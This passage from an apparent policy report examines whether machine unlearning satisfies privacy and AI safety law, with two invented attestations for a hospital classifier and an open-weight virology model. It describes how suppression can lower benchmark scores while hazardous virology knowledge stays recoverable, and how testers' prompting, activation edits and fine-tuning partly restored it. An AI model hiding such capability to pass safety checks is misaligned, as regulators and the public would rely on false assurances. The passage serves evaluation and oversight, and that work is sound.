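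The European Commission's chapter lets a developer skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that qualifies as safe. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on simple benchmarks. Suppression can easily lower those scores, as earlier sections showed, so a model with hidden virology knowledge could meet this condition. The chapter also requires that there be no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased, and regulators should rely on that condition when the developer has used unlearning.

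In *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' reports with these requirements. One practice it recorded was reporting whether a model succeeded within five attempts in tests on chemical, biological and similar weapons. This is more informative than a single-attempt score, for the reasons given in the previous section.

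The table matches each legal demand with the closest technical standard.

| Source of the demand | What the developer must show | Closest standard | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 17 | It has erased the person's data | Comparison with a retrained reference | Whether the duty covers weights, and how close is close enough |
| EDPB opinion | Nobody is likely to get training subjects' data by reasonable means | Elicitation test, supported by design records | The threshold for "insignificant" |
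| FTC orders | It has destroyed models built with the data | Certified procedure | Whether imitations of the old model count |
| California privacy law | It has deleted covered personal information, including in AI systems that can output it | Elicitation test | How to delete information from weights, and whether a filter is enough |
| EU code, safety chapter | Its safety measures withstand realistic attacks | Elicitation test, including model tampering | The pass mark |

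### Legal scholars on unlearning

Few legal scholars think that unlearning alone can satisfy these laws. *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, argues that unlearning often meets privacy law's requirements in form but not in purpose. It recommends that regulators treat unlearning as a partial remedy, alongside collecting less data, differential privacy and close oversight. It also says the remedy should be proportionate, with targeted unlearning for less serious violations and destruction of the whole model for the worst.

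One recommendation is to use filters for everyday safety and exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests, because such unlearning gives auditors a record they can check. This is sensible for the hospital, but there may be no certified method for a large language model.

If a model is exactly indistinguishable from one trained without the data, it contains no trace of that data. Hutson and colleagues also warn that traces may remain even when the two models are statistically indistinguishable, which is too strong if taken literally. The remaining risks are that someone could infer the deleted information from other people's data or by comparing the new model with the old one. Better unlearning would not solve either problem.

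Bogen and colleagues likewise doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance. They want policymakers to consider what counts as a reasonable best effort when a developer relies on an imperfect method. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, are more hopeful about using it to comply with the AI Act, but they argue that this depends on researchers filling the technical gaps and policymakers clearing up the legal ambiguities.

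Enforcement matters as well as wording. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) studies the optimal inspection intensity and level of unlearning certification. Inspectors also need good tests. Suppose a developer saves €1 million by cheating instead of retraining, the fine is €20 million, and an inspection has a 50% chance of catching a developer who cheats. The average fine for cheating is then larger than the saving if the regulator inspects more than 10% of developers. If an inspection has only a 4% chance of catching the cheating, the average fine is €800,000 even when the regulator inspects every developer, which is less than the developer saves.

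### How officials can read a formal claim

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has dealt with a similar problem for differential privacy. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft written for NIST, explained how non-specialists should assess a differential privacy claim. NIST published the final version in March 2025, with changes meant to make the wording more precise.

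The draft arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid. The top contains ε and the unit of privacy, which defines whose data, or how much of it, the guarantee protects. The middle layers cover the algorithm, whether the software implements it correctly, security, and accidental leaks. The bottom layers cover who can get access, who counts as an attacker, and how the organisation collects the data. Each part depends on those beneath it, so an assessor has to examine them all.

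Unlearning claims also need to state the unit they cover. If a hospital promises ε = 0.1 for each of a patient's 14 notes, the guarantee for all 14 together is weaker, at ε = 1.4, and that is probably the number the patient cares about. Near and Darais warn against directly comparing guarantees that have the same ε but different units.

They describe ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases, and note that many real systems use values up to 20, whose effect depends heavily on the situation. They add that a leak of the raw data removes the protection completely. A leaked copy of the model from before unlearning has much the same effect.

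Near and Darais hope that standards will eventually allow certification, so that people can rely on a guarantee without understanding the mathematics. Until something similar exists for unlearning, the attestation has to contain the details.

### An attestation for the patient's notes

The hospital could sign a statement like this one. The details are invented, and the first row contains an overclaim that the second corrects.

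| Part | Statement dated 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overclaim | Our AI no longer holds or reveals any information about the patient. |
| Corrected claim | The hospital trained version 8 of its readmission classifier without the patient's 14 listed notes. Version 8 has answered every query since 2 December 2026. |
| Forget set | The 14 notes filed under the patient's number, listed in a confidential annex. |
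| Adversary | Anyone who can query version 8, including someone with a copy of the notes. The classifier returns only "high" or "low". |
| Method | The hospital retrained from new random weights, and repeated the data preparation and choice of settings without the notes. An auditor reran the training on the hospital's machines and got identical weights. |
| Numbers | ε = 0 and δ = 0, compared with the same training procedure run without the notes. As a check, the hospital trained 40 more classifiers without them. Version 7 was more confident about the notes than all 40; version 8 ranked 17th of 41. |
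| Not tested | Comparisons with saved answers from version 7; mentions of the patient in other people's notes; leaks about patients who remain. |
| Still held | The patient's medical file, which the hospital has a legal duty to keep, and encrypted backups of version 7 until 1 March 2027. |
| Expiry | When the hospital replaces version 8, restores an older version or trains on the patient's data again. |

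The overclaim is false because the hospital still has her file, and version 8 may predict her readmission correctly from similar patients. The corrected claim covers only what the hospital did, and an auditor can check it against the training records. ε and δ are zero because of the full retraining. The comparison with 40 other classifiers only checks for blunders, such as loading the wrong version.

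The method covers data preparation and settings because her notes could have influenced those too. If the hospital had used her notes to decide which medical terms the classifier would use, retraining only the weights would have left some of the notes' influence in place.

This claim describes a past event, so a better attack invented next year won't make it false. It still needs an expiry rule, because the hospital will eventually change the system. If a technician restores version 7 after a server failure, the claim will still be true of version 8 but will no longer apply to the classifier in use.

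The attestation also reveals that the patient asked for deletion, so the hospital should give it only to her and to people entitled to check it, and should publish at most a general description of the procedure.

### An attestation for the open-weight model

The virology developer has no forget set, so its statement has to rely on tests. These results are also invented. The control is a published model of similar size that another team trained on filtered text.

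| Part | Statement dated 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overclaim | The developer has removed hazardous virology from the model, and nobody can use it to work with dangerous viruses. |
| Corrected claim | Within the budget below, outside testers got useful answers to 2 of 60 laboratory tasks. With the same budget, they got useful answers to 1 of 60 from the control. |
| Capability | Finding faults in laboratory work with dangerous viruses. The tasks are harmless substitutes, which the testers drew at random from a list that the developer had not seen. |
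| Adversary | A trained biologist with the weights, 1,000 published virology papers and $20,000 of rented computing. |
| Method | The developer fine-tuned the model to unlearn virology. Six outside specialists then had 20 working days to attack it with prompts, changes to its activations, and 240 fine-tuning runs of up to 10,000 steps at six learning rates. |
| Numbers | At most about 10% of such tasks would succeed under the same attack, with 95% confidence. The WMDP biology score was 64% before unlearning, 27% afterwards and 52% after the strongest attack. The control reached 49% after the same attack. |
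| Not tested | Search tools or documents added to the prompt; languages other than English; merging with another model; larger budgets. |
| Expiry | 3 June 2027, or earlier if anyone gets clearly better results within the same budget. |

The developer can't claim that nobody will get help, because its own testers got help twice. Saying the capability was "removed" is also too strong. The WMDP score rose from 27% to 52% under attack, and the similar rise in the control suggests, but doesn't prove, that most of this came from the new papers. Allowing for chance, the true difference between the two models could be anywhere from about one point in the control's favour to seven points in the other direction. The comparison is also rough because they are different models.

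The results of 2 and 1 out of 60 are too close to show which model is safer, but they give a regulator some idea of how often this attack works. The 10% limit applies to tasks like those on the list, and a real attacker may need help with only one.

This statement could be true and still be a good reason to block the release. The testers did not try search tools, which anyone could add to a downloaded model. The EU code requires testers to match the tools they expect the model to have in use, so a developer following it would have to test with search tools. This omission is important because supplied passages helped even the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues.

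Expiry also works differently here, because the claim depends on what attackers can do. The European Commission's chapter requires developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would fail. They must update their report when something seriously undermines that case, such as a much better testing method. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, with some exceptions.

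One exception applies when the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the tools and access available to it have not changed. A new fine-tuning method could make published weights far more dangerous, so a developer should retest when attacks improve rather than invoke this exception because the weights are the same.

Retesting can't undo a release, but websites that host the model can still treat an expired attestation as a warning, and it can inform decisions about the next model. The European Commission's chapter mentions a safer sequence, in which the developer keeps the weights private at first and gradually widens access. The virology developer could offer the model through its own interface for six months, invite attacks on the weights in a secure setting, and publish the weights only if the renewed attestation still supports release.
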